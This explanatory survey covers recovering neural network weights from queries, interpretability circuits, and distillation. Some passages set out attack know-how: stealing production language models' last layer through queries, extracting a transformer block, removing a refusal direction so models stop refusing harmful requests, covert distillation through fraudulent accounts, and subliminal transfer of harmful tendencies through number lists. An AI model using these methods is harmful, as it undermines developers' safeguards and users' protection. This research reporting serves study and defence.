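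Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, estimated how often networks with random weights have this extra freedom to change weights without changing outputs. The chance of having none fell towards zero as networks got deeper, and rose towards one as their layers and inputs got wider together. Some of the freedom comes from units that never activate, and some from connections between two units that are never active at the same time. Modern networks are both deep and wide, and training changes their weights, so it is hard to tell from these results how identifiable they are. Checking each pair of consecutive layers wouldn't be enough to show that a whole network is identifiable, because Gegenfurtner and colleagues constructed networks in which every such pair is identifiable but the whole network isn't.

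This ambiguity is a problem for someone who hopes to learn the original's mechanism from its behaviour, but not for someone who only wants a copy.

### How many queries are enough

These theorems assume that the observer knows the output for every input. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) proved in *Finite Probes Suffice* that, for a network with $q$ parameters and a smooth (specifically, analytic) activation such as tanh, the outputs for $2q+1$ inputs determine the whole function. Almost any choice of inputs works, and the same inputs work for every network with that layout.

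No such list exists for ReLU networks. Whatever inputs the observer fixes in advance, somebody can hide a small bump between two of them:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.04)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.05)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.06)$$

This is zero everywhere except between 0.04 and 0.06, so an observer who tests 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on will see only zeros. But Sarangi and colleagues prove that if another network has the same layout as a ReLU network and agrees with it on enough random inputs, the two are probably close on average. For a given accuracy, the number of inputs needed grows in proportion to $L\,q\ln q$, where $L$ is the number of layers.

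Access to the hidden layers makes the problem far easier. A unit with 784 inputs has 785 unknowns, counting its bias. If an observer can record the unit's inputs and output, and can undo the activation, each recording gives one linear equation. 785 suitable recordings are therefore enough, and the same network inputs work for every unit in the layer. For a smooth network with 784 inputs, 512 hidden units and ten outputs, 785 inputs are enough if the observer can record the hidden layer, while the guarantee for outputs alone requires 814,101.

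The theorem for outputs alone doesn't give a practical way to find the weights. Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, tried to recover networks of this shape, with 407,050 parameters, along with smaller ones. They trained each original network, the teacher, on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. They then trained several student networks, each with four times as many hidden units, to reproduce the teacher's ten output numbers. The extra units help training find a good match. When a student matches the teacher for every input, its units either duplicate the teacher's or contribute nothing useful, so the researchers could group the duplicates, merge each group into one unit and fine-tune the result.

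An earlier version of this method worked for up to 256 hidden units but failed at 512 when the queries were the teacher's own 60,000 training images. The table gives the recovery error for 512 units as the cosine distance between the original and recovered weights, which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

| Queries | Number | Average error | Worst unit |
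|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 60,000 | 0.715 | 0.903 |
| With random rotations | 180,000 | 0.0175 | 0.870 |
| New images stitched from nine patches | 180,000 | 0.0053 | 0.577 |
| With biased noise | 180,000 | 0.000000025 | 0.00000033 |

Biased noise means making two copies of each image, one with random amounts added to every pixel and one with random amounts subtracted. Noise that was equally likely to brighten or darken each pixel failed. Beiser and colleagues think the biased version works because it moves the hidden units' total inputs across the curved part of the activation function, while most other changes to the images barely move them.

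They attribute the first failure to having too few queries for so many parameters. But 60,000 images with ten outputs each give 600,000 numbers, more than the network has parameters, and tripling the number of images by adding rotations still left at least one unit almost unrecovered. The choice of queries seems to have mattered more than their number. The students matched the teacher closely on the digits, with a mean squared error of about 0.0001, but their error on pictures of clothing was about 5. A small error on familiar inputs was therefore weak evidence that the students had recovered the weights.

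With suitable queries, Beiser and colleagues also recovered a 512-unit teacher network starting from only 5,000 images. However, all their networks had a single hidden layer and an activation function chosen partly for numerical accuracy. Deeper networks remain difficult to recover. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) calls its experiments "assisted extraction" because several stages used information from inside the network, including the true weights of earlier layers.

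### The last layer of a language model

A language model gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It calculates the scores by multiplying an internal list of numbers by a large matrix, its last layer. If the internal list has 768 numbers and there are 50,000 tokens, each prompt produces 50,000 scores, all calculated from just 768 numbers. After 768 sufficiently different prompts, every new list of scores is a weighted sum of the earlier ones, so an observer can find the length of the internal list by counting the lists of scores collected before this happens.

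Carlini and colleagues used this in 2024 to recover the last layer of production models through ordinary queries. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, explains what their method can and can't determine. Many models rescale the internal list to a fixed length just before the last layer, which places it on a high-dimensional sphere. The last layer's matrix stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid, and the ellipsoid's shape determines the matrix up to a rotation or reflection. More queries can't remove that ambiguity, because rotating every internal list and undoing the rotation in the matrix leaves all the scores unchanged.

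Khilar tested this on a toy model with an internal width of 64. Even with heavy noise added to the scores, the count was still 64, while the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise. The count can be lower than the model's actual width. Carlini and colleagues found 757 for GPT-2 Small, an older language model with a width of 768. Khilar's explanation is that the model's internal lists effectively vary in fewer directions than the full width allows.

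An attacker can learn much less about the layers beneath from the outputs. In another of Khilar's toy models, the signals entering the layer below have 64 numbers but vary in only eight directions. The first matrix in that layer has $32\times64=2{,}048$ weights, and $32\times56=1{,}792$ of its degrees of freedom affect only the 56 directions that never occur. An attacker could change those 87.5% of the matrix's degrees of freedom without altering any output. Adding two hidden units that cancel each other would also leave the outputs unchanged.

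Khilar thinks this is why nobody has extended the attack past one layer. The toy model only partly supports that, because Khilar built the restriction to eight directions into it and leaves open what happens in realistic models. The hidden weights also have no effect on any signal that occurs, so a copy could do without them. The layer's behavior in the eight directions in use can still be identified in principle, up to symmetries. A more ordinary obstacle is that counting independent replies works on a layer that only multiplies and adds, but the layers beneath it also apply nonlinear functions.

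The newest work approaches those layers separately. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) attacks one block of a transformer, the design behind most language models. A block contains an attention step, which mixes information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network. The attack sends in one token at a time, so there is nothing to mix, and subtracts a known quantity to isolate the feed-forward network's output. It then fits a network twice as wide as the original and uses that network's kinks as the starting point for fitting one of the right width. Large language models stack dozens of blocks, and an outsider sees only the last one's output.

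### Why brains are harder

Exact recovery has relied on a known layout, precise outputs and a very large number of chosen queries, none of which is available for brains. The layout matters because a network with one hidden layer can produce the same ramp as a network with two. Behaviour alone doesn't reveal a brain's wiring.

The attacks need precise outputs because they compare outputs at neighbouring inputs. If a network rounds its outputs to two decimal places, measuring a slope of 1 to within 1% can require a step as large as 1, which may cross several kinks. A person's responses to the same question vary from one trial to the next by far more than this rounding error.

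A person answering one query every five seconds without sleeping would need more than ten days to get through the 180,000 that Beiser and colleagues used for a single hidden layer. A human brain has roughly $10^{14}$ synapses. If each counted as one parameter and the $2q+1$ rule applied, the queries would take over six million years at one per second. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the rule doesn't apply to brains and one response can carry many numbers.

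Recovering all of a network's weights produces a copy of the network but doesn't explain how it works. Someone who recovers all 407,050 parameters of the digit-reading network has the same white-box access as the people who trained it, and like them would still have to find out how it tells a 3 from an 8.

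## Finding the algorithm when the inside is open to view

Someone who can see and change every part of a system still has to work out what the parts do. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understood. The Apple I computer used this chip, and Atari's games console used an almost identical version. The behaviours they studied were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire, and remove any transistor.

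They also knew what a good answer would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch its other parts on or off. One part might then add the numbers in two registers, small stores that hold one number each. The adder is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors.

The simulation was a copy of a physical chip. The Visual6502 team had removed the casing with chemicals, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections. Engineers know exactly how a single transistor behaves, so the wiring diagram was enough to make a simulation that runs the games, even if nobody knew which transistors made up the adder.

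### What the methods found

Jonas and Kording began by removing one transistor at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, and a different game would have produced a different list, but somebody studying a brain this way might conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

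They then compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few were strongly tuned to certain brightnesses, as neurons in visual areas are. None of the five they plotted directly helped set the brightness, and the tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation.

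Other methods came closer. One test measures whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly suggested that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A method that summarised the whole chip's activity in six signals picked out the processor's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Both are important to how the chip works, but they fall far short of describing the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions.

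The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between brain and chip "provocative, but misleading", according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Critics point out that brains are variable and highly redundant. Jonas and Kording accept that the two are very different, but argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has one type of transistor, never behaves randomly and is tiny.

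A more serious limitation is that the researchers only watched the games start up. They couldn't play them, and they chose not to run simpler programs because nobody can do the equivalent with an animal. They acknowledge that removing transistors might have told them more if the processor had been doing the same calculation at every step. An engineer with full access would probably begin with a program like that. The study is good evidence that recording everything during a complicated behaviour doesn't reveal the algorithm, but much weaker evidence about what someone could learn by choosing exactly what the system computes.

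*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* also left open what would count as success. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) responds with a formal definition, and argues that a good account should preserve both the function a system computes and how the system computes it. For example, the fast Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies through a particular arrangement of small steps. An account that gave the right frequencies without that arrangement would leave out the algorithm.

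### Swapping activations

Researchers who study trained neural networks can choose the inputs and run much cleaner experiments. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out a network's algorithm from its internal parts. One of its main methods is to run a network on one input while replacing some of its internal signals, called activations, with those from a run on another input.

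The language model GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the right completion is "John". A researcher runs the altered sentence and saves the outputs of the model's attention heads, the 144 components that move information between words. She then runs the original sentence, but at the last word she replaces the outputs of a few chosen heads with the saved ones. If the model now gives "John" a higher score than "Mary", replacing those outputs was enough to change its answer. She repeats this with many pairs of sentences, and if the same small set of heads changes the answer in, say, more than 90% of the pairs, she has found a circuit for the task.

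Swapping a component's signal for the one it produces on a different input is more informative than deleting the component. Removing a transistor from the processor's clock stops every game, so we learn little about any of them. After a swap, the component's signal is still a normal one, so a change in the answer shows what information the component was carrying.

The circuits can be small. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) studied sums in GPT-J, a language model with 448 attention heads, and found that swapping 20 of them had more than 80% of the effect of swapping them all. This shows where the information passes, but the researcher still has to work out what the heads do with it.

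### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for the algorithm in small transformers they had trained to add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after dividing by 59. A clock does the same with 12, since three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The networks learned to represent each number as a point on each of several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each circle.

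In what Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm, the network adds the two angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it has to use identities such as $\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$. These require multiplying a number that depends on one input by a number that depends on the other, which an attention step can do.

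In the pizza algorithm, the network finds the midpoint between the two points. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. For 0 and 1, it is also at 15° but close to the rim, and for 5 and 8, it is on the opposite side of the centre, at 195°. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on this line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line. The network therefore only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to, as if the circle were a pizza cut into thin slices. This requires absolute values but doesn't require multiplying the inputs together, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value because $|z|=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$.

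The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 11 and 5, although the answers are 2 and 4. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs are close enough to opposite to cause mistakes. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one can be close together on another.

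The two algorithms give the same answers when they work, but they give different scores to those answers. For inputs $a$ and $b$ and a possible answer $c$, a single circle contributes

$$\text{clock: }\cos(w(a+b-c))\qquad \text{pizza: }\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

where $w$ sets the spacing of the numbers. When $c$ is correct, the clock's score is always 1, while the pizza's gets smaller as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary, learned attention to one whose attention was fixed and so couldn't multiply the inputs.

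| Measurement | Fixed attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of changing each input slightly | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| How little the correct answer's score depends on a − b, from 0 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

"The Clock and the Pizza" concludes that the network with fixed attention uses the pizza algorithm and the other uses the clock. With only one circle kept in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

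Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute the clock half of that conclusion. They downloaded the trained networks and examined the units that respond to a given circle. In both networks, the total inputs to those units varied almost entirely in two dimensions and filled a disc, as midpoints do. The clock algorithm would place them on the rim. They also proved that if each unit adds a wave that depends on $a$ to a wave that depends on $b$, and the positions of the two waves follow the same distribution, the result must be a disc or a doughnut shape. They think the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already proposed that one abstract algorithm covers all such networks.

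The evidence for the disc is strong, but the two networks' scores still depend on $a-b$ to very different degrees. Whether they use two algorithms or two versions of one depends partly on how much detail the word "algorithm" covers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* attributes a form of the clock to GPT-J, and conjectures that circles protect against errors because numbers arranged along a line would need extremely precise positions. The attribution to GPT-J may need the same scrutiny. Two and a half years after the two networks first appeared, researchers who could read every weight still disagreed about how the networks add numbers below 59.

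### More than one right explanation

Sometimes a single network fits several explanations equally well. Consider a network that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers yes if exactly one of them is 1. It has two hidden units:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

The network outputs yes if $h_1-2h_2$ is more than 0.5. One explanation is that $h_1$ detects whether at least one input is on, $h_2$ detects whether both are, and the network outputs yes for "either but not both". Replacing the value of $h_1$ or $h_2$ with its value for any other pair of inputs always has the effect that this explanation predicts. Another explanation is that the two units together store a count of the inputs that are on, and the network outputs yes if the count is one. Replacing both values at once confirms this explanation too. No experiment on the network could show which is the real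 algorithm, because both explanations are true of it.

Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that the lack of a unique explanation is a general problem. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, summarise the result as a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and circuits. A researcher may find a circuit first, then look for an algorithm that describes it, or start with a candidate algorithm and look for parts of the network that match. Neither approach guarantees a unique explanation, however much data the researcher has.

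Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't remove the ambiguity. Researchers often want a circuit to reproduce the behaviour (faithfulness), include everything relevant (completeness) and contain nothing unnecessary (minimality). Niels and Iván studied one influential formal version of these criteria in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*. They showed that a circuit can pass all three tests while containing a smaller circuit that also passes them. Removing a component can even make an incomplete circuit complete.

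Finding the smallest circuit can also be very hard. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which gives more than $10^{43}$ possible sets. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many forms of the search are NP-hard or worse for ordinary layered networks, and that even getting close to the best answer is hard. Some more modest searches are efficient, such as removing heads from a circuit one at a time until removing any other head would spoil the behaviour. For GPT-2 small this takes at most 10,440 tests, but the result may not be the smallest circuit, because two heads that cancel each other out might be removable only together.

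Adolfi and colleagues' results, like the cryptographic results about learning from behaviour, are for the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to analyse. But the results do explain why researchers rely on shortcuts that come with no guarantee.

Sun and Toneva avoid the need for a unique explanation by asking only whether two networks share an explanation. They count two explanations as the same if every network that fits one also fits the other. To test whether two networks share an explanation, they alter parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour, which gives variants that should have the same explanation as the original. They then check whether a network's internal signals resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The networks' score, called congruity, is 1 if the two kinds of comparison are indistinguishable and 0 if a network always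 resembles its own variants more.

They tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list first and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting. They also compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models, a family of language models of different sizes, on the task with Mary and John. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which matches earlier reports that the families use different circuits.

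If this holds more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a large one. But only the hand-written algorithms in the test had a known right answer. For the language models, Sun and Toneva relied on other researchers' circuits both to make the variants and to check the result.

### The price of a claim about mechanism

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a network's inner workings. Each claim states that some quantity is above a threshold, such as "swapping these three heads changes the answer more than 90% of the time". The experimenter needs a rule for when to stop and assert the claim, with a probability of at most $\alpha$ of ever asserting it if it is false. The paper calls such a rule a certificate.

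The cost depends on the false alternative that is hardest to rule out. Let $\theta$ be the network's true mechanism and $\theta'$ a mechanism that would make the claim false. An experiment $a$ has results with probabilities $P_\theta^a$ under one and $P_{\theta'}^a$ under the other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, is the average evidence per trial against $\theta'$: the average logarithm of how many times more probable the result is under $\theta$. If a fraction $w_a$ of the trials goes to each experiment, the information distance is

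$$D^*(\theta)=\max_{w}\;\inf_{\theta'}\;\sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(P_\theta^a\,\|\,P_{\theta'}^a\right)$$

The infimum picks out the most elusive false alternative, and the maximum picks the best mix of experiments against it. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim reliably. If it is positive, a certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs an average of at least

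$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. He and colleagues also give a procedure that approaches this minimum as $\alpha$ gets smaller, even if the experimenter knows nothing about the mechanism in advance.

Suppose that swapping the three heads really works 95% of the time, and the experimenter accepts a 5% chance of error. The hardest alternative to rule out is a success rate of exactly 90%, so

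$$D^*=0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.90}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.10}\approx0.0167$$

Since $\ln 20$ is about 3.0, the experimenter needs at least 180 trials on average. If the true rate were 91%, $D^*$ would be about 0.00057 and the minimum would be about 5,200 trials. Reducing the gap to a fifth of its size multiplies the minimum number of trials by almost thirty.

### A pair that behaviour cannot separate

He and colleagues built two networks for which $D^*$ is exactly zero when the experimenter sets the input and reads the output at one chosen moment. Each has four units that can be on or off. One network is recurrent, and each of its units receives signals from the other three and tends to switch on if an odd number of them are on. The other is a feed-forward chain in which each unit after the first imperfectly copies the one before. The input is the state of the first unit, and the output comes two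 steps later.

In the recurrent network, each of the other three units contributes to the output along two routes. These contributions cancel because the output depends only on whether the total is odd or even. The input contributes along three routes, so it does not cancel. With noise in the units, the output matches the input about 58% of the time. The chain copies the input twice, each time with a reliability of 0.697, which also gives 58%. An experimenter therefore could not tell which network is in the box from trials at that delay, however many they ran.

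Looking inside helps distinguish the two networks, because the second unit in the chain depends only on the first, while in the recurrent network it also depends on the third and fourth. If the experimenter records one such unit after setting the starting states, the evidence reaches odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials on average, even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

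The pair is a precise example of the unfolding argument, which Doerig and colleagues made in 2019 about theories in which consciousness depends on feedback between a system's parts. They argued that a feed-forward system could reproduce the behaviour of any system with feedback, so behaviour could never confirm such a theory. Their main target is integrated information theory, because it measures consciousness by how much influence on its own past and future states a system loses when its parts are cut off from one another. This quantity, $\varphi$, is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain.

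He and colleagues proved that for every recurrent network of the kind they studied, a feed-forward network can produce the same behaviour at any chosen delay. They accept that behaviour alone therefore can't show which kind of network a system is. But each feed-forward equivalent matches the recurrent network only for a particular delay or recording, so another measurement reveals the difference. This answers the claim that nobody could tell such systems apart, but it doesn't show that the feedback has anything to do with consciousness.

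Partial access to a network can also fail to reveal its mechanism. When one unit in a four-unit network was never recorded, mechanisms whose $\varphi$ differed by up to 1.13 bits could produce identical recordings from the other three, so longer recordings of the same kind wouldn't have helped. In networks with several hidden units, setting one of them directly was enough to distinguish mechanisms that had looked the same. Most neurons in a brain go unrecorded, so the ability to intervene in the right place may help researchers more than a larger dataset.

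Some claims take many trials to test even when they seem to hold by a wide margin, because at certain points a tiny change in a network makes $\varphi$ jump. Near one of these jumps, $\varphi$ exceeded a threshold of 0.5 bits by about 0.39 bits, but $D^*$ was $0.594h^2$, where $h$ is the distance to the jump. With $\alpha=0.05$, the minimum is about 3,150 trials at $h=0.04$ and 12,600 at $h=0.02$, although $\varphi$ hardly changes between the two. Circuit size jumps in the same way, since a set of heads passes a 90% threshold if it works 90.1% of the time but not if it works 89.9% of the time.

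### The same skill with different circuits

He and colleagues measured circuits in ten versions of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The versions differ only in the random numbers that set their starting weights and the order of the training data. On the task with Mary and John, all ten were 91–99% accurate. With a 90% threshold, one attention head was enough to carry the answer in two versions, while four versions needed two heads and three needed three. In the remaining version, no pair was enough, and the smallest set the search found had five heads.

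The circuit can also change while the skill stays the same. In one version, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from training step 20,000 to the end at step 143,000, but the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. An explanation of the model at one point in training could have been wrong a few thousand steps later. However, five heads might together do what one head does elsewhere, so a different circuit size doesn't prove that the algorithm has changed.

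He and colleagues then tested seven larger language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each test they recorded the claim, the candidate heads and the predicted number of trials. They certified 220 of 223 claims that a small set of heads was enough, using between 32 and about 45,000 swaps for each. The number of trials was within the predicted range for 89% of them. The usual practice of estimating success rates from a batch of prompts is much less reliable. With 100 prompts, claims that were false by half a percentage point passed 38% of the time.

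Proposing the candidates took about eight million swaps, compared with 340,000 for the certificates. Showing that a circuit was sufficient took far fewer swaps than showing that no smaller one would do. One good example proves that three heads are enough, but proving that no pair is enough means ruling out every pair, which took 100,000 to 300,000 swaps per model.

### Whether full understanding is a sensible aim

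The argument against trying to understand a whole network is that there may be no short algorithm to find. Jonas and Kording similarly argue that proposing and testing hypotheses may eventually lead somebody to the right model of the brain if the brain is simple, but may never converge if it isn't. Experts still dispute how networks do addition modulo 59, even though it is about as simple as a learned task can be. Sun and Toneva observe that nobody can easily write down a complete algorithm for predicting the next word, and that a search for the relevant circuit may return the entire model.

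They also state that interpreting a model that solves a complex task is at least as hard as designing an algorithm for the task by hand. This would settle the comparison in favour of building, at least where copying means recovering the algorithm. But it assumes that an algorithm is equally hard to obtain either way. A full explanation would be a working design, but someone reading it from a network has evidence that an inventor lacks. Zhong and colleagues, for example, had no earlier description of the pizza algorithm and learned it by studying a network that already used it.

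The other defence is that much of the value of looking inside doesn't depend on a full explanation. Language models trained to follow instructions usually refuse harmful requests, and earlier work had suggested that this depends on a single direction in their internal signals, meaning a particular pattern of activity across many units. He and colleagues certified this in five models with only 120 to 200 trials each. Removing the direction cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%, and adding such a direction made the models refuse nearly all harmless requests. Counting how often a model refuses could not have shown that its refusals were so easy to remove.

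People who argue against pursuing full understanding could accept all of this, since it shows the value of asking narrow questions. An auditor checking whether a safeguard is fragile can stop once that question is answered. But rewriting a mind's algorithm for new hardware requires every step that matters to its behaviour, and a list of the attention heads that carry an answer leaves out the steps that produce it.

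## Training a new system on a mind's behaviour

Copying by imitation doesn't require finding those steps. In distillation, the student network only has to learn to give the same answers as the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to 2006, when Buciluă and colleagues trained a small model to reproduce the predictions of a large group of models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues developed the version most people now use.

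### How distillation works

A network that classifies images gives each possible label a score and then turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores are $s_1,\dots,s_K$, the probability of label $k$ is

$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. At $T=1$ these are the network's ordinary probabilities, and a higher temperature brings them closer together. This helps because trained networks usually put nearly all the probability on one label. For example, a teacher might give a handwritten 3 the scores below (leaving out the other seven digits):

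| Label | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 98.0% | 71.5% |
| 8 | 2 | 1.8% | 18.8% |
| 7 | 0 | 0.2% | 9.7% |

A student that trains on the correct label learns only that the image is a 3. The teacher's probabilities also show that this 3 looks more like an 8 than a 7. Researchers call this extra information "dark knowledge". *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) notes that if several labels have high probabilities, the image probably lies close to the boundary between them.

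Training repeats the same steps many times:

1. Run the teacher on an input and record its probabilities at the chosen temperature.
2. Run the student on the same input and calculate the loss, a number that measures how far its answer is from the teacher's and from the correct label.
3. Change the student's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the loss as

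$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y,p_s)+\alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_t^{(T)}\,\|\,p_s^{(T)}\right)$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, is large when the student gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The second is zero when the student's probabilities at temperature $T$ match the teacher's. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues found that giving the correct labels a small weight helps. A small student usually can't match its teacher exactly, so it helps if its errors lean towards the right answer.

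We can see the difference in a student that starts by giving all three labels the same probability. Training on the correct label would lower its scores for 8 and 7 equally, while training on the teacher's probabilities at $T=3$ would lower the score for 7 about 1.6 times as much as the score for 8. Raising the temperature weakens the adjustments from the teacher's probabilities roughly in proportion to $1/T^2$, so the factor $T^2$ keeps the teacher from losing influence to the correct labels.

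Outsiders often see only the answer a model chose. To estimate a probability of 1% to within a tenth of its value, they would have to ask the same question about 10,000 times. A person also gives one answer at a time, and remembers the question, so repeated answers are not independent. A system trained to imitate a person therefore has much poorer data than a student network gets from its teacher.

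### What an existing teacher saves

Distillation can take far less computation than the training that produced the teacher. In one experiment in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), creating the teacher took an estimated 1,243 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), and training the student took about 57. The experiment also compared the student with a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results without showing the model a teacher's answers. After training on a similar amount of text, the student scored 14.03 and the other model 10.17, up from about 7.1 at the start. When each model had five attempts at a problem and only the best counted, the student's lead fell from 3.86 points to 1.95, a gap that could be due to chance.

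The saving depends on somebody having already trained the teacher. Without an existing teacher, the whole project would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours. Likewise, evolution and upbringing have already produced the people that an imitator would copy, so the imitator only has to record them and train the copy.

A student can also do better than its teacher. *RLiD* (2026) ran a teacher on practice tasks, kept only its decisions from successful attempts, and trained a smaller model from a different family on them. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the teacher scored 67.4 and the student 69.3, compared with 57.9 when the student learned by reinforcement learning alone. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the small model reached 80–86% after 11–14 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and at least 99.3% on new games after copying the teacher's successful decisions.

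A student that outscores its teacher is not functionally equivalent to it. The researchers removed the teacher's failures from the data, so the student imitated an improved version of the teacher. This is useful if the goal is a capable system, but a faithful copy of a particular mind would have to reproduce the original's mistakes, because they are part of its input-output function.

AI companies object to rivals using this method on their models. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said this method lets a company acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them itself. A competitor's accusation is weak evidence of how much the rivals gained, but it suggests that Anthropic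 believes black-box access is enough to copy something valuable.

### Whether the student inherits the algorithm

The loss includes nothing about how the teacher works, so the student could even be a different kind of machine. In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, the students are networks of logic operations that learn only from their teachers' outputs. Some methods also train the student's hidden layers to resemble the teacher's, but they require access to the teacher's internals.

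In practice, students often fail to learn even the whole input-output function. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton and colleagues gave students the same design as their teachers, so an exact match was possible. The students still disagreed with their teachers on many new inputs, largely because training didn't find the matching weights. Students that matched their teachers more closely weren't always more accurate, so a good test score doesn't show that a copy is faithful. Beiser and colleagues did recover a teacher's weights by training students on its answers, but the teacher had one hidden layer and they chose the queries carefully.

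A teacher that writes out its reasoning reveals more of its method. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) found that a student quickly learned its teacher's concise way of reasoning. It also compared two teachers of similar accuracy and found that the student did worse when its teacher had learned to write shorter answers. The shorter answers may have left out steps that the student needed to see. If so, a system learning to imitate people would learn more from recordings of them talking through a problem than from a list of their conclusions.

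In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. They told a model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else. They then trained another copy of the same base model on the lists. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Some models that had learned to give harmful answers also passed on part of that tendency through lists of numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

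The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. A short calculation helps to explain why. Let both models start with weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's later training change its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by about $\delta=\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is a positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together weight by weight and adding up the results gives

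$$\Delta\cdot\delta\approx\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

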